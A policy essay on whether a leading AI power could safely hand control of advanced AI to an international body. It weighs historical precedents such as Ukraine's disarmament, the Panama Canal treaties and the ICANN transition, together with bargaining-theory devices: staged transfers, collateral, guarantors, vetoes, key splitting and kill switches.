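When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited around 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the world's third-largest stock, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). In May 1992 it committed to giving them up and joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but its parliament hesitated until November 1994. The law it then passed would take effect only if the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees in a proper legal document, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

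Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine less than three weeks later. The text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has only six points. The three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from using force against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allowed, and not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies.

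The memorandum includes very little about how to respond to a breach. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In any other dispute over the promises, they would "consult". The English title refers to "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles, which are equally valid, use the word for guarantees. American negotiators had insisted on the weaker English word because a guarantee suggested a duty to fight, like the one the United States owed its NATO allies. Ukraine did not get the security guarantees it had demanded (Euromaidan Press, 2014).

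Ukraine did get some things that nobody could take back. Russia supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States paid for much of the dismantling. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, a little over 19 years after signing the memorandum. Ukraine called for the consultations it was entitled to, and Russia's foreign minister refused to meet his Ukrainian counterpart. President Putin argued that if Ukraine had had a revolution, as its new leaders said, then it was a new state and Russia had signed nothing with it. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, but this did not change its terms. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion, and the Western powers sent weapons and money but no troops.

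How much Ukraine gave up in 1994 depends on whether it ever controlled the nuclear weapons on its soil. On one view, it could never have used them. Moscow held the launch codes, and the long-range missiles were better suited to a war with the United States than to one with a neighbour. Ukraine also couldn't make new warheads, and keeping the old ones safe would have been expensive during an economic crisis.

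Others argue that possession of the weapons mattered more than the codes. Ukrainian troops guarded the sites, and Ukraine had one of the largest missile factories in the former Soviet Union and many engineers who knew the systems. Given time, Ukraine might have bypassed the locks or reused the nuclear material. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because nothing else would reliably deter Russia.

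Ukraine probably gave up the option of building a deterrent rather than a deterrent it already had. Building one would have taken a year or more, during which Russia would have had a strong reason to attack and the West might have cut Ukraine off. The invasion therefore doesn't prove that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, but it does show how little the written promises were worth once a much stronger signatory wanted to break them and the others had no duty to fight. A leader in AI would be giving up a technology it already knows how to use, so it would want firmer promises than Ukraine got.

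### The Panama Canal

The United States had controlled the Panama Canal and a strip of land on either side since the early 1900s. Panamanians resented this, and riots in 1964 killed more than twenty people. The canal was also easy to sabotage. General Omar Torrijos, Panama's ruler, later said that he would have attacked it if the US Senate had rejected the treaties that he and President Jimmy Carter signed in September 1977. Keeping the canal was therefore becoming harder for the Americans, and they could hope to go on using it without owning it.

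One of the two treaties dealt with the transfer. According to countrystudies.us, Panama would gain legal jurisdiction over the Canal Zone when the treaty took effect, although the United States would keep jurisdiction over its own citizens for another thirty months. The treaty took effect in October 1979 and ran until noon on 31 December 1999. Until then, an American agency ran the canal, with five Americans and four Panamanians on its board. Its chief administrator was an American until 1990 and a Panamanian after that. This gave Panamanian staff two decades to learn to run the canal before their country took over.

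The other treaty, the United Nations' *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1977), has no end date. It commits Panama to keeping the canal open to ships of all nations on equal terms. After 1999 only Panama may run the canal or keep troops in the country, unless Panama and the United States agree otherwise. But the US Senate required changes before it would approve the treaty. In an emergency, American warships may go to the head of the queue. If anyone closes the canal or interferes with it, either state may independently take whatever steps it thinks necessary to reopen it, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". Another clause denies the United States any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs, but the US government would decide for itself whether it was reopening the canal or intervening in those affairs.

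Even with these rights, each treaty passed the Senate by only one vote more than it needed. Other countries can sign a protocol in which they agree to respect the canal's neutrality but don't promise to defend it. Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake de permanente neutraliteit en exploitatie van het Panamakanaal* (1977), an entry in the Dutch government's database of laws, lists the arrangement as in force since 1985.

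The United States never needed an outside guarantor for the Panama Canal treaties because it could enforce them itself. In December 1989 it invaded Panama to remove the dictator Manuel Noriega, and President George H. W. Bush cited protecting the treaties as one of his reasons. The United States handed over the canal on schedule ten years later.

When the United States transferred the canal to Panama, Panama was the side that had to rely on a promise. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump said that the United States should take the canal back and refused to rule out military force. Panama still runs the canal, but the transfer, which had looked final for 25 years, turned out to depend partly on who was president of the more powerful country.

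### The internet's naming system

Computers find websites through the domain name system, which turns memorable names into numerical addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, has managed the central parts of this system since 1998. It worked under a contract with an agency of the US Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk.

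The US government had said from the beginning that it meant to give up this role. Rosenzweig, Gattuso and colleagues note in *Protecting Internet Freedom and American Interests* that it kept putting this off, partly because it valued the influence and partly because it doubted that ICANN could do its job without supervision. In March 2014 NTIA (2014) announced that it intended to hand the role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning companies, engineers, users and governments. It asked ICANN to gather these groups and develop a plan.

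NTIA would not accept a plan that put a government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. The plan also had to keep the system secure, stable and open. These conditions ruled out the recipients that Americans feared most, such as a UN agency in which China and Russia would have votes. Congress also cared a great deal about who would take over. In a statement collected by ICANN (2014), one legislator wrote that "under no circumstances" should the contract pass to a government.

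The participants then spent two years working out who could discipline ICANN once the American government gave up its oversight. Until then, NTIA's power to give the contract to somebody else had kept ICANN in check. New bylaws gave the groups that make up ICANN's community the power to reject its budget, block changes to its basic rules and remove its directors. An independent panel could also issue binding rulings against it. These powers were in place before the contract expired on 1 October 2016, so ICANN didn't have to promise to accept them later. Four American states sued at the last moment to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it.

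The naming system went on working much as before, perhaps because so little changed. Campaigners for internet freedom, in a statement carried by IFEX, had welcomed the announcement but noted that the American role had not been particularly "hands-on". ICANN stayed in California, within the jurisdiction of American courts, and an American company still maintains the master list. In 2020, California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and it did. In an extreme case, the operators of the internet's main name servers could also stop following ICANN's list, and ICANN would have no way to force them to follow it.

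### How the cases compare

| | What the giver risked | Time to complete | What the giver kept | Who backed the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war factions | Its survival | Usually months or a few years | Sometimes army posts, seats or a region | An outside power, in six of the eight settlements |
| Ukraine | A possible deterrent against a stronger neighbour | About two and a half years from the January 1994 agreement | Its ordinary army, but no way to recover the warheads | Nobody with a duty to fight |
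| Panama Canal | One waterway and the land around it | 22 years from signing | A permanent claim to use force to keep the canal open | The United States itself |
| Internet naming | A supervisory role it rarely used | Two and a half years from the announcement | American courts' authority over ICANN | ICANN's bylaws and American courts |

The United States gave up the Panama Canal and its oversight of ICANN, but neither transfer could have threatened its survival. A hostile government in Panama could have cost it money and slowed its navy, and a badly run ICANN could have caused a great deal of disruption. The United States would not give up the atomic bomb until every safeguard was working.

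Panama and ICANN were also much weaker than the United States. Panama gained a canal and ICANN gained some independence, but neither became strong enough to resist it. The leader in the earlier illustration could have kept 70 but could enforce only 40 after a handoff, whereas the United States could still enforce nearly everything it wanted from the canal. Ukraine, by contrast, gave its warheads to the country it had most reason to fear, and a faction that disarms may leave its enemy with the only army.

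The speed of a transfer does not by itself determine whether the giver regrets it. Ukraine's transfer of its nuclear weapons and the United States' transfer of internet oversight took almost the same time, but only Ukraine came to regret it. Panama's long transition probably helped train staff and calm American voters, but the United States would have been just as able to retake the canal after five years as after twenty-two. A slow transfer protects the giver only if the giver can still stop or reverse it when something goes wrong.

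These cases can't establish what makes a handoff succeed. Apart from Walter's 41 wars, they are a few examples chosen because they are well known, and several possible causes occur together. In both American transfers, the stake was modest, the receiver was weak and the giver kept ways to enforce the terms, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. States also tend not to offer transfers that would endanger them, so the transfers that take place will look safer than the ones AI might require.

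For AI, the closest parallel depends on what the leader hands over. If an outside board gained a say over testing while the models stayed on the leader's chips, the leader would risk about as little as the United States did when it gave up oversight of internet naming. If the leader gave up its models, chips and staff to a body that could then outbuild it, its position would be closer to that of a rebel army entering the assembly camps, whose safety depends on who guards them.

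## Can stages, advance payment, collateral or guarantors make a handoff safe?

A rebel army entering an assembly camp would be safer if it could hand in its rifles in batches and get something in return for each. A leader in AI could give up control in the same way. The laggards could also pay the leader in advance, either side could leave valuable property with a third party as collateral, or an outsider could promise to punish whoever breaks the deal.

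### Ten small steps instead of one large one

In the earlier example, a handoff raises the total value of advanced AI from 100 to 130 but lowers what the leader can enforce from 70 to 40. If the handoff happens all at once and the other members never pay, the leader is 30 worse off.

Suppose the handoff is now split into ten equal steps. The leader loses 3 at each step, and the members gain 6 if the benefits of cooperation arrive at the same pace. Any payment between 3 and 6 per step leaves both sides better off, as long as the members can't take it back. With a payment of 4.5, each side gains 1.5 per step. If the members accept a step and then refuse to pay, the leader loses 3 and hands over nothing more.

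In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the million into many small gifts, each can test the other while risking only one gift at a time. Schelling also suggests settling minor matters first, for practice. The American and Chinese talks on methods for testing models could serve this purpose, though they would reveal little about how either government would behave when much more was at stake.

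Instalments are also easier to fund than a single advance payment, because the members could pay for the third step with what they gained from the first two.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studies a strong country that threatens a weaker one and can't bind itself to stop. One large payment is unlikely to buy peace, because the strong country can take the money and repeat the threat the next day. Regular payments work better because an attack would end them. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly payments.

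A stream of payments to the strong country can keep the peace even if the payments make that country stronger, provided both sides care only about their average gains. In one example, war would bring the strong country 1 per period if it had received nothing, and more as the payments grew. The payments rise over time but level off at about 1.6. For a handoff, this suggests that whichever side could later break the deal should receive its gains gradually. Members that get control in instalments have to keep paying the leader to receive the rest.

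The stream of payments can fail if each loss hurts more than the last, because the weaker country may then prefer an early war to payments that slowly ruin it. In a handoff, a leader might likewise fear falling from 43 to 40 much more than falling from 70 to 67, if it needs the last few units to defend itself. The members would then have to make larger payments later, and the leader would want to know before the first step that they could afford them.

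### When the steps stop being small

Copying the model weights would be one large step, like crossing the river in Fearon's model. If it came first and moved 21 of the 30 units the leader stands to lose, the members would gain 42 at once. That is more than the whole surplus of 30, so it meets the condition for a breakdown in Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004).

The leader could divide this step by handing over older models first. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so a seven-month-old American model would give Chinese developers little that they don't already have. A six-month-old model would move them forward by about a month. The leader could then keep shortening the delay by a month at a time, which would split one large transfer into seven smaller ones, unless a single new model brought a sudden jump in ability. It could also let members use its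 models remotely and gradually raise their quotas, which it could cut again if they stopped paying.

The end of the schedule causes another problem. Suppose the leader moves first in each step and the members then pay 4.5. If they refuse to pay, they save 4.5 but lose the 1.5 they would have gained from each remaining step, so from the eighth step on they do better by refusing. A leader that foresees this won't take the eighth step, but then the members have no reason to pay for the seventh. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the leader won't take even the first.

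The two sides can avoid this by making each step smaller than the last. If each step transfers a fifth of whatever remains, the members always gain more by paying than by refusing. In the first step they would pay 9 and could expect to gain 12 from the rest, and both figures then shrink in the same proportion. But the handoff is never complete, which the laggards would have to accept. After ten steps, the leader still holds about 11% of what it set out to give up.

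Schelling recommends keeping minor disputes open while a large settlement is still ahead, so that the two sides always have something to negotiate. Continuing trade in chips or minerals could give the members a similar reason to keep their promises, if they still needed that trade once they had the AI.

Technology can also advance faster than a schedule allows for. Suppose the two sides have completed five steps, so the leader can enforce 55 and has received 22.5. A breakthrough then makes the members' half of the chips powerful enough to dictate terms, and what the leader can enforce drops to 40. The leader ends up with 62.5, less than the 70 it would have had by keeping control. If the members had been paying two steps ahead, the leader would have 71.5, but the members would have lost 9 if it had walked away. The breakthrough could also favour the leader, which might then stop the handoff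 and keep what it had been paid.

It would be safer to tie the steps to what AI can do than to the calendar. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes something similar for slowing development. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself or an unusual jump in chip use, and both would slow or pause specified work when these signs appeared. Wagman argues that this can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has consequences serious enough to deter it.

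In a staged handoff, the same signs could trigger a pause in development until the next transfer was complete. But both sides would have to trust the measurements, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest developers will want to keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

### Paying before the leader gives anything up

In the example, an advance payment of 30 to 60 could replace the members' promise. The payment has to keep its value in a world with advanced AI and stay out of the members' reach. Few of the laggards' assets meet both conditions.

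| What the laggards could offer | Would it keep its value? | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds | It would still buy goods, but it would be a shrinking share of the world's wealth | Yes, by freezing accounts, defaulting or causing inflation |
| Shares in the receiving body | Yes, if the body earns profits | Yes, by issuing new shares or withholding dividends |
| Shares in their chip companies | Probably for some years, until AI helps others replace them | Yes, by nationalising the companies |
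| Long supply contracts | As long as the leader needs the goods | Yes, by banning exports |
| Chip factories and power stations on the leader's soil | Yes, while hardware and energy limit AI | Only by force, though they could withhold spare parts |
| Minerals stockpiled on the leader's soil | Probably | Only by force |
| Land or mining rights in their own countries | Probably | Yes, by cancelling the rights |

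The leader's goals determine how much the shrinking value of cash matters. Suppose the laggards pay a sum equal to 10% of the world's yearly output, and AI then makes the world economy ten times larger. The payment is now worth 1% of yearly output. If prices haven't risen, it still buys as many homes and hospitals as before, which may satisfy a government that mainly wants its citizens to live well. But a government that wants to remain more powerful than its rivals will care about the payment's share of world output.

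Equity in the receiving body grows with the AI economy, but it is closer to a promise than a payment, because the board could sell its services to members at prices that leave no profit for shareholders. A supply contract is also only a promise until the supplier delivers the goods. The Dutch government could block a ten-year order for lithography machines at any time, but it would have much more trouble recovering a machine already running in an American factory.

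Assets on the leader's own territory therefore look like the best form of payment. Laggards could build chip factories there, as the Taiwanese company TSMC has done in Arizona, and fill warehouses with scarce minerals. But these assets would also help the leader restart the race, so the laggards might prefer to pay with power stations or minerals that have many other uses. Any assets on the leader's territory are safe only while the leader can defend it against the receiving body.

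Laggards could also weaken themselves. The former leader could then enforce more of what it was promised, so it would need a smaller payment. Chadefaux gives examples of states that reduced their own military strength to calm a rival. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, though they could have marched back within a day. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed about 2,700 missiles, which would have taken much longer to replace. But a laggard that disarmed first would be highly vulnerable if the leader then refused to hand over its AI, so it would want to disarm in stages too.

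### Chips as collateral

A leader that might take the payment and keep its AI could reassure the laggards by putting up collateral, which it would lose if it broke its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could do this through escrow, where an independent third party holds the collateral, and they identify three difficulties.

An aggressive leader that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the leader can keep using while someone else holds it. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host might seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the leader could get the deposit back a number of years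 after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

Growth from AI could make today's deposit trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Few governments would give up world domination to keep their artefacts, so chips seem like more practical collateral.

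A fixed share of the leader's chips would work better as collateral than a fixed number. If all its chips are worth 200 to the leader and it would gain 50 by trampling its rivals, it would have to keep more than a quarter of them abroad. If both figures grew tenfold, the threshold would still be a quarter, whereas a fixed number of today's chips would soon be obsolete. But losing the chips would hurt the leader only until it replaced them, so it would have to keep a larger share abroad if it could replace them quickly.

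A dominant state might seize back chips it had placed with a host as collateral, using the same forces it was using against its rivals. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to overcome the host and its other victim at the same time. That is harder, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it, and a host that expected to lose might not want to provoke such a state.

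The host must also keep its own promises. It could raise the rent, try to copy model weights from the chips, or invent a violation as an excuse to seize the chips. Spreading them across several countries would limit what any one country could gain.

### Making the receiving body put up collateral

The same device could protect the former leader. In the example, the members gain 40 by breaking their promise, so they will keep it if they would lose more than 40 by breaking it. They could place some of the body's data centres, worth 45 to it, on the former leader's territory and run them remotely. If the members then stopped sharing the benefits, the former leader could shut the data centres down, leaving the members 5 worse off than if they had kept their promise.

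But the chips must not be too useful to the former leader. It receives 80 while the members keep their promise. If it seized the chips and the members stopped sharing, it would have the 40 it could enforce plus the value of the chips. If the chips were worth 20 to it, it would have 60 and would do better not to seize them. If they were worth 45, it would have 85 and would want to seize them even though nobody had cheated. Good collateral is therefore valuable to the body but nearly useless to whoever holds it. The chips would meet this condition if a mechanism let the former leader destroy them but not use them.

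The holder also needs a clear rule for when to act. Schelling notes that the parties may have to base a bargain on something they can observe, even if it isn't exactly what they care about. For example, a rule that the former leader must receive a model within 30 days of everyone else is much easier to check than a rule that its access must be "fair".

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest cite as a partial precedent, made punishment nearly automatic. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto continued suspension but had no veto over the sanctions' return, an arrangement close to what Baruch wanted in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used this rule to restore the sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Automatic punishment is also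 dangerous if the reported breach didn't happen. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such a mechanism should include a way to stop it, because a dominant state might use that to escape punishment.

Ordinary courts could help with smaller breaches. Schelling describes a company's right to be sued as "the power to accept a commitment", since nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue. A receiving body that kept property in several countries and accepted their courts' authority would be easier to trust than one with full legal immunity.

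### Who could police the receiving body?

A guarantor must be strong enough to defeat the body it polices, or at least hurt it badly. Walter found that outside guarantees were associated with lasting settlements in civil wars, and in most of those cases the guarantors were far stronger than the factions. But a body with the world's best AI might be stronger than any state outside it.

The guarantor only has to make the members lose more from breaking a promise than the 40 they would gain, which may not require winning a war. A coalition that controlled important chip supplies could probably impose such a loss in the body's early years. As the body became more self-sufficient, the coalition would need powerful AI of its own to keep up, and the race that the handoff was meant to end would continue between them. A guarantor strong enough to defeat the body might also be able to take it over,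 so the former leader would have to trust the guarantor as well.

The guarantor must also want to act. Suppose enforcing the promise would cost it 10, and the members offer it 15 of their gains to stay out. It will act only if protecting the former leader is worth more than 25 to it. A neighbour that fears being the body's next victim might care that much, but a distant state with good trade relations with the body probably wouldn't.

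Guarantors can make their promises more believable by giving up some of their freedom. Schelling observes that a small force of troops that cannot escape makes a state more committed to full resistance, and he interprets defence treaties between strong and weak countries similarly. A guarantor of an AI agreement could station its own guards and engineers in the body's data centres. The members then couldn't take full control of those sites without confronting the guarantor's people.

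### Sabotage as a substitute

If no outsider is strong enough, the former leader and the other members may have to police one another. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can already deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state doesn't need the best AI to make such a threat, as long as it can still reach the other side's data centres.

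A former leader could threaten sabotage to protect its share, but nobody would believe a threat to destroy every data centre over a modest breach. Schwarz and Sonin find that a threat is much more effective if the side making it can carry it out in small parts or take a step that only risks a conflict. Suppose the former leader would lose 60 in an all-out conflict, and the members are withholding 40. The former leader won't deliberately start a conflict in which it would lose more than it could recover. But it might take a visible step with a 10% chance of leading to one, if the members would give way when no conflict followed. The expected loss is 6, and the 90% chance of recovering 40 gives an expected gain of 36. Members who understand this may keep their promise without any sabotage taking place.

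Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England, and threatened to publish the letters. Publishing them all would have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court didn't take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few short extracts, and the court gave way.

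In Schelling's example, recipients won't believe a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds, but they may believe one that threatens to cut the aid slightly after each misuse. A former leader could similarly respond to a late payment by disrupting one data centre for a day.

But d'Eon was a blackmailer, and a former leader could use the same methods to demand more than the members had promised. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the side that can make such threats may be able to take almost all of the other side's gains from peace. The other members could also threaten the former leader's data centres, and each side might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

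Some proposals would give every member the means to halt development, such as remote off-switches, and would put data centres far from cities so that a state could destroy them in an emergency without killing many people. These measures would help a former leader stop the body from building a more dangerous system, but would be less effective against models that the body had already trained and copied. They would help the former leader recover a lost share of the benefits only if the other members gave in to a threat to halt development or destroy the data centres.

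The threat would also weaken if the body moved its chips to hidden or hardened sites, or if its AI became better at defending networks than anyone else was at attacking them. The founders would therefore have to ban such sites and start inspections before the handoff, while the leader could still refuse to hand over control if it found a banned site.

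## Would votes, vetoes and shared keys protect the leader?

A leader could keep some of its control from the start instead of relying on threats to win back its share after a handoff. It might hold enough votes to block decisions, keep some of the chips in its own territory, or hold one of several keys that together unlock the model weights.

### A project with an American majority

Forethought's January 2026 proposal for an international AGI project combines all of these devices. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote it, made it very concrete so that others could criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

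The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to chip production. They would stop training frontier models on their own and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI for the project.

Votes would follow ownership, except that companies and individuals would get none. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries that comply with the limits on frontier training would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

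Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions include which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

Suppose for now that all the equity carries votes. The United States can pass any ordinary decision alone, and nobody can pass anything without it, because everyone else holds 48% combined. For a major decision, it needs almost another 15% of the votes and the support of at least five other founders. Any four founders can block a major decision, because only five would remain in favour and six are needed.

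Four founders of average size would together own 7.5% of the project, yet they could stop the United States from deploying a model after it had paid 52% of the cost. A veto lets its holder block decisions, but it doesn't help the holder get anything that requires a new one. Once the United States has given up its own frontier training, it loses if the model isn't deployed.

The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which had a partial solution. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that important decisions at first needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay the United States on those decisions but not block it forever.

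An AI treaty could also give every founder access to each new model automatically, unless two thirds voted to withhold it. The United States could then use its votes to protect access it already had, but it could also stop the others from withholding a dangerous model.

### Whom each rule protects

| Rule | Whom it protects | From what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of votes for the United States | United States | Other members outvoting it | Four founders can still block deployment |
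| Two thirds of votes and founders for major decisions | Other founders | The United States choosing the AI's values or releasing weights alone | The United States still makes ordinary decisions alone |
| Half the data centres on American soil | United States | Other members cutting off its computing power | It could seize those data centres |
| Kill switches for all founders | Other founders | An American takeover once AGI exists | One founder might halt the whole project |
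| Weights that six founders must unlock | Other founders | The United States taking the weights for itself | Six others could unlock them without it |

The list of major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty doesn't include the project's budget, the choice of its director or the start of a training run. The United States could apparently decide all three alone. Enforcing the agreement is on the list, so the United States could veto its own punishment for breaking it. In 1946 Baruch insisted that no great power should have such a veto.

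The two-thirds rule may also restrain the United States less than it seems to. Until someone buys the 23% of the equity on sale, only the other 77% carries votes, and the United States holds 67.5% of those votes, just over two thirds. The same is true if companies buy all of the 23%, since their shares carry no votes. Other countries would have to buy more than 1% of the project to bring the American share below two thirds. That figure would rise to 11% if the 10% for countries that comply with the training limits carried no votes either.

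In that case, only the six-founder requirement would stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty leaves it out. This is probably an oversight, but the other founders should correct it before signing.

### The keys don't match the votes

The founders could split control of the weights by encrypting them and dividing the key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. If unlocking the weights should take two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require six holders, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

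Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of which exclude the United States. As the proposal stands, six of the other eight founders could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, although they could never win a vote to do it. They could also run the model, because half the data centres would be in their countries. The split is meant to guard against American defection, but it exposes the United States to defection by its allies.

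The founders could correct this by dividing the key unequally. Suppose the United States gets four pieces, the other eight founders get one each, and it takes nine pieces to unlock the weights. The other eight would be one piece short without the United States. The United States would still need five partners, so unlocking the weights would take six founders, as before. But the United States could now lock everyone out by destroying its pieces. It might be tempted to do so if it had secretly kept a copy of the model.

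### What would persuade Washington

Forethought argues that the project would let the United States entrench its dominance, because it would largely control the only project allowed to build AGI. It would also gain in several more specific ways:

- **Money.** Other countries would share the cost of training runs, the largest of which might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.
- **People.** Foreign researchers might be unwilling to help build AGI that would leave the United States wholly dominant. Leading American researchers might also accept strict security more readily in an international project than in a purely national one.
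- **Chips.** The project would be first in line for the best chips, and its suppliers could agree not to sell to countries that broke the rules.
- **Limits on power at home.** Foreign partners would make it harder for one person or agency to take control of AGI.

The last benefit would appeal more to American citizens than to a president who wanted that control. The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because the other founders would pay only 15% and private companies can already raise enormous sums. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

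Access to chips seems a better reason to join, particularly if the supplier countries threaten to withhold equipment otherwise. Forethought thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, but doubts that they will. Leaders who did expect this would give up much more for a secure supply of chips, but they would probably also be more reluctant to let four allies block a deployment.

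Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States gave up its voting majority there. It began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

But the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink, and it cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite. It was trading away influence that it expected to lose anyway. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI is growing.

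### Safer for the leader, worth less to the laggards

A leader that keeps more control has less to fear from a handoff, but the laggards also gain less. More invented numbers can illustrate this using the earlier example, in which the leader gets 70 and the others 30 without a deal.

| What the leader gives up | Total value | What the leader can still enforce | How much it depends on promises to reach 70 | Most the others can gain |
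|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Sole control over the most dangerous uses | 112 | 67 | 3 | 12 |
| Sole control over all major decisions | 120 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| All control | 130 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

With these numbers, a shared veto over the most dangerous uses gives the most benefit for the risk. The others can gain up to 12, and an advance payment of only 3 would protect the leader. Real benefits might fall off in a similar way, because a veto over releasing a model that can design pathogens, for example, helps everybody and adds little to a rival's strength.

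But the leader would keep its models, chips and staff, so its lead could go on growing. A shared veto that raises the laggards' payoff from 30 to 42 this year is worth much less to them if the leader can ignore it in three years. The laggards may accept the veto as a first step and still demand more before the lead becomes decisive.

Forethought's proposal shows how little a design can offer China, the rival that matters most. China isn't a founder, because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse to include it. It could join later by buying equity, but even the whole 23% on sale wouldn't let it block a major decision alone, because the nine founders together hold 67%. It would also need the project's permission to train its own large models.

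If China stayed outside but complied with the rules, it would get cheap but restricted access to models, a share of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project's members would decide whether China still qualified for these benefits. A government that rejects permanent second place is unlikely to find this attractive.

Forethought accepts this weakness because it considers a UN-led project less feasible and wants to make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. That is reasonable if the main aim is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. But the proposal settles how allies would share control and leaves the American rivalry with China largely unresolved.

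### Votes and physical possession

Members will obey a vote only while they would lose more by ignoring it. Suppose the project builds AGI and the American government sends soldiers into the data centres on its soil. The voting rules would then matter very little, because the government would hold half the chips. It would probably have most of the staff too, since the likely contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or American-owned.

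The other founders could respond with the kill switches. If a switch is triggered by a stop signal, soldiers can defeat it by cutting the cable that carries the signal. Bostrom describes a more robust version, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to American data centres. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive, so cutting the cable shuts them down.

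Requiring more messages would make it harder to keep the data centres running after a seizure, but it would also let fewer countries shut them down. Suppose nine foreign countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from four of them to keep running. Any six countries could then halt the data centres by staying silent, so no single country could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. But after a seizure, Washington would need only four of the nine to cooperate. Whoever occupies the building could also try to modify the chips to run without the messages.

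The switches don't have to be perfect to deter a seizure. If the United States would gain 50 by seizing the project but lose 60 if the switches worked, it would hold back as long as it thought they had at least a 45% chance of working. If AGI raised the prize to 500 and the loss stayed at 60, that chance would have to be about 89%. Switches that are reliable enough when the members sign may therefore be too unreliable by the time they are needed.

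The United States might refuse switches that would let a single member, such as New Zealand, halt the whole project. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each of the eight other founders owned 5%, one member acting alone could destroy only 5% of the project's computing power, but all eight together could destroy 40%. Small threats like these are also more believable, as d'Eon's were.

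Each side in Intelsat physically controlled something the other needed, which helped to support the voting rules. The American government had a monopoly on the rockets, and other countries could refuse to build or allow the ground stations. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce such commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Selling shares instead of handing over control

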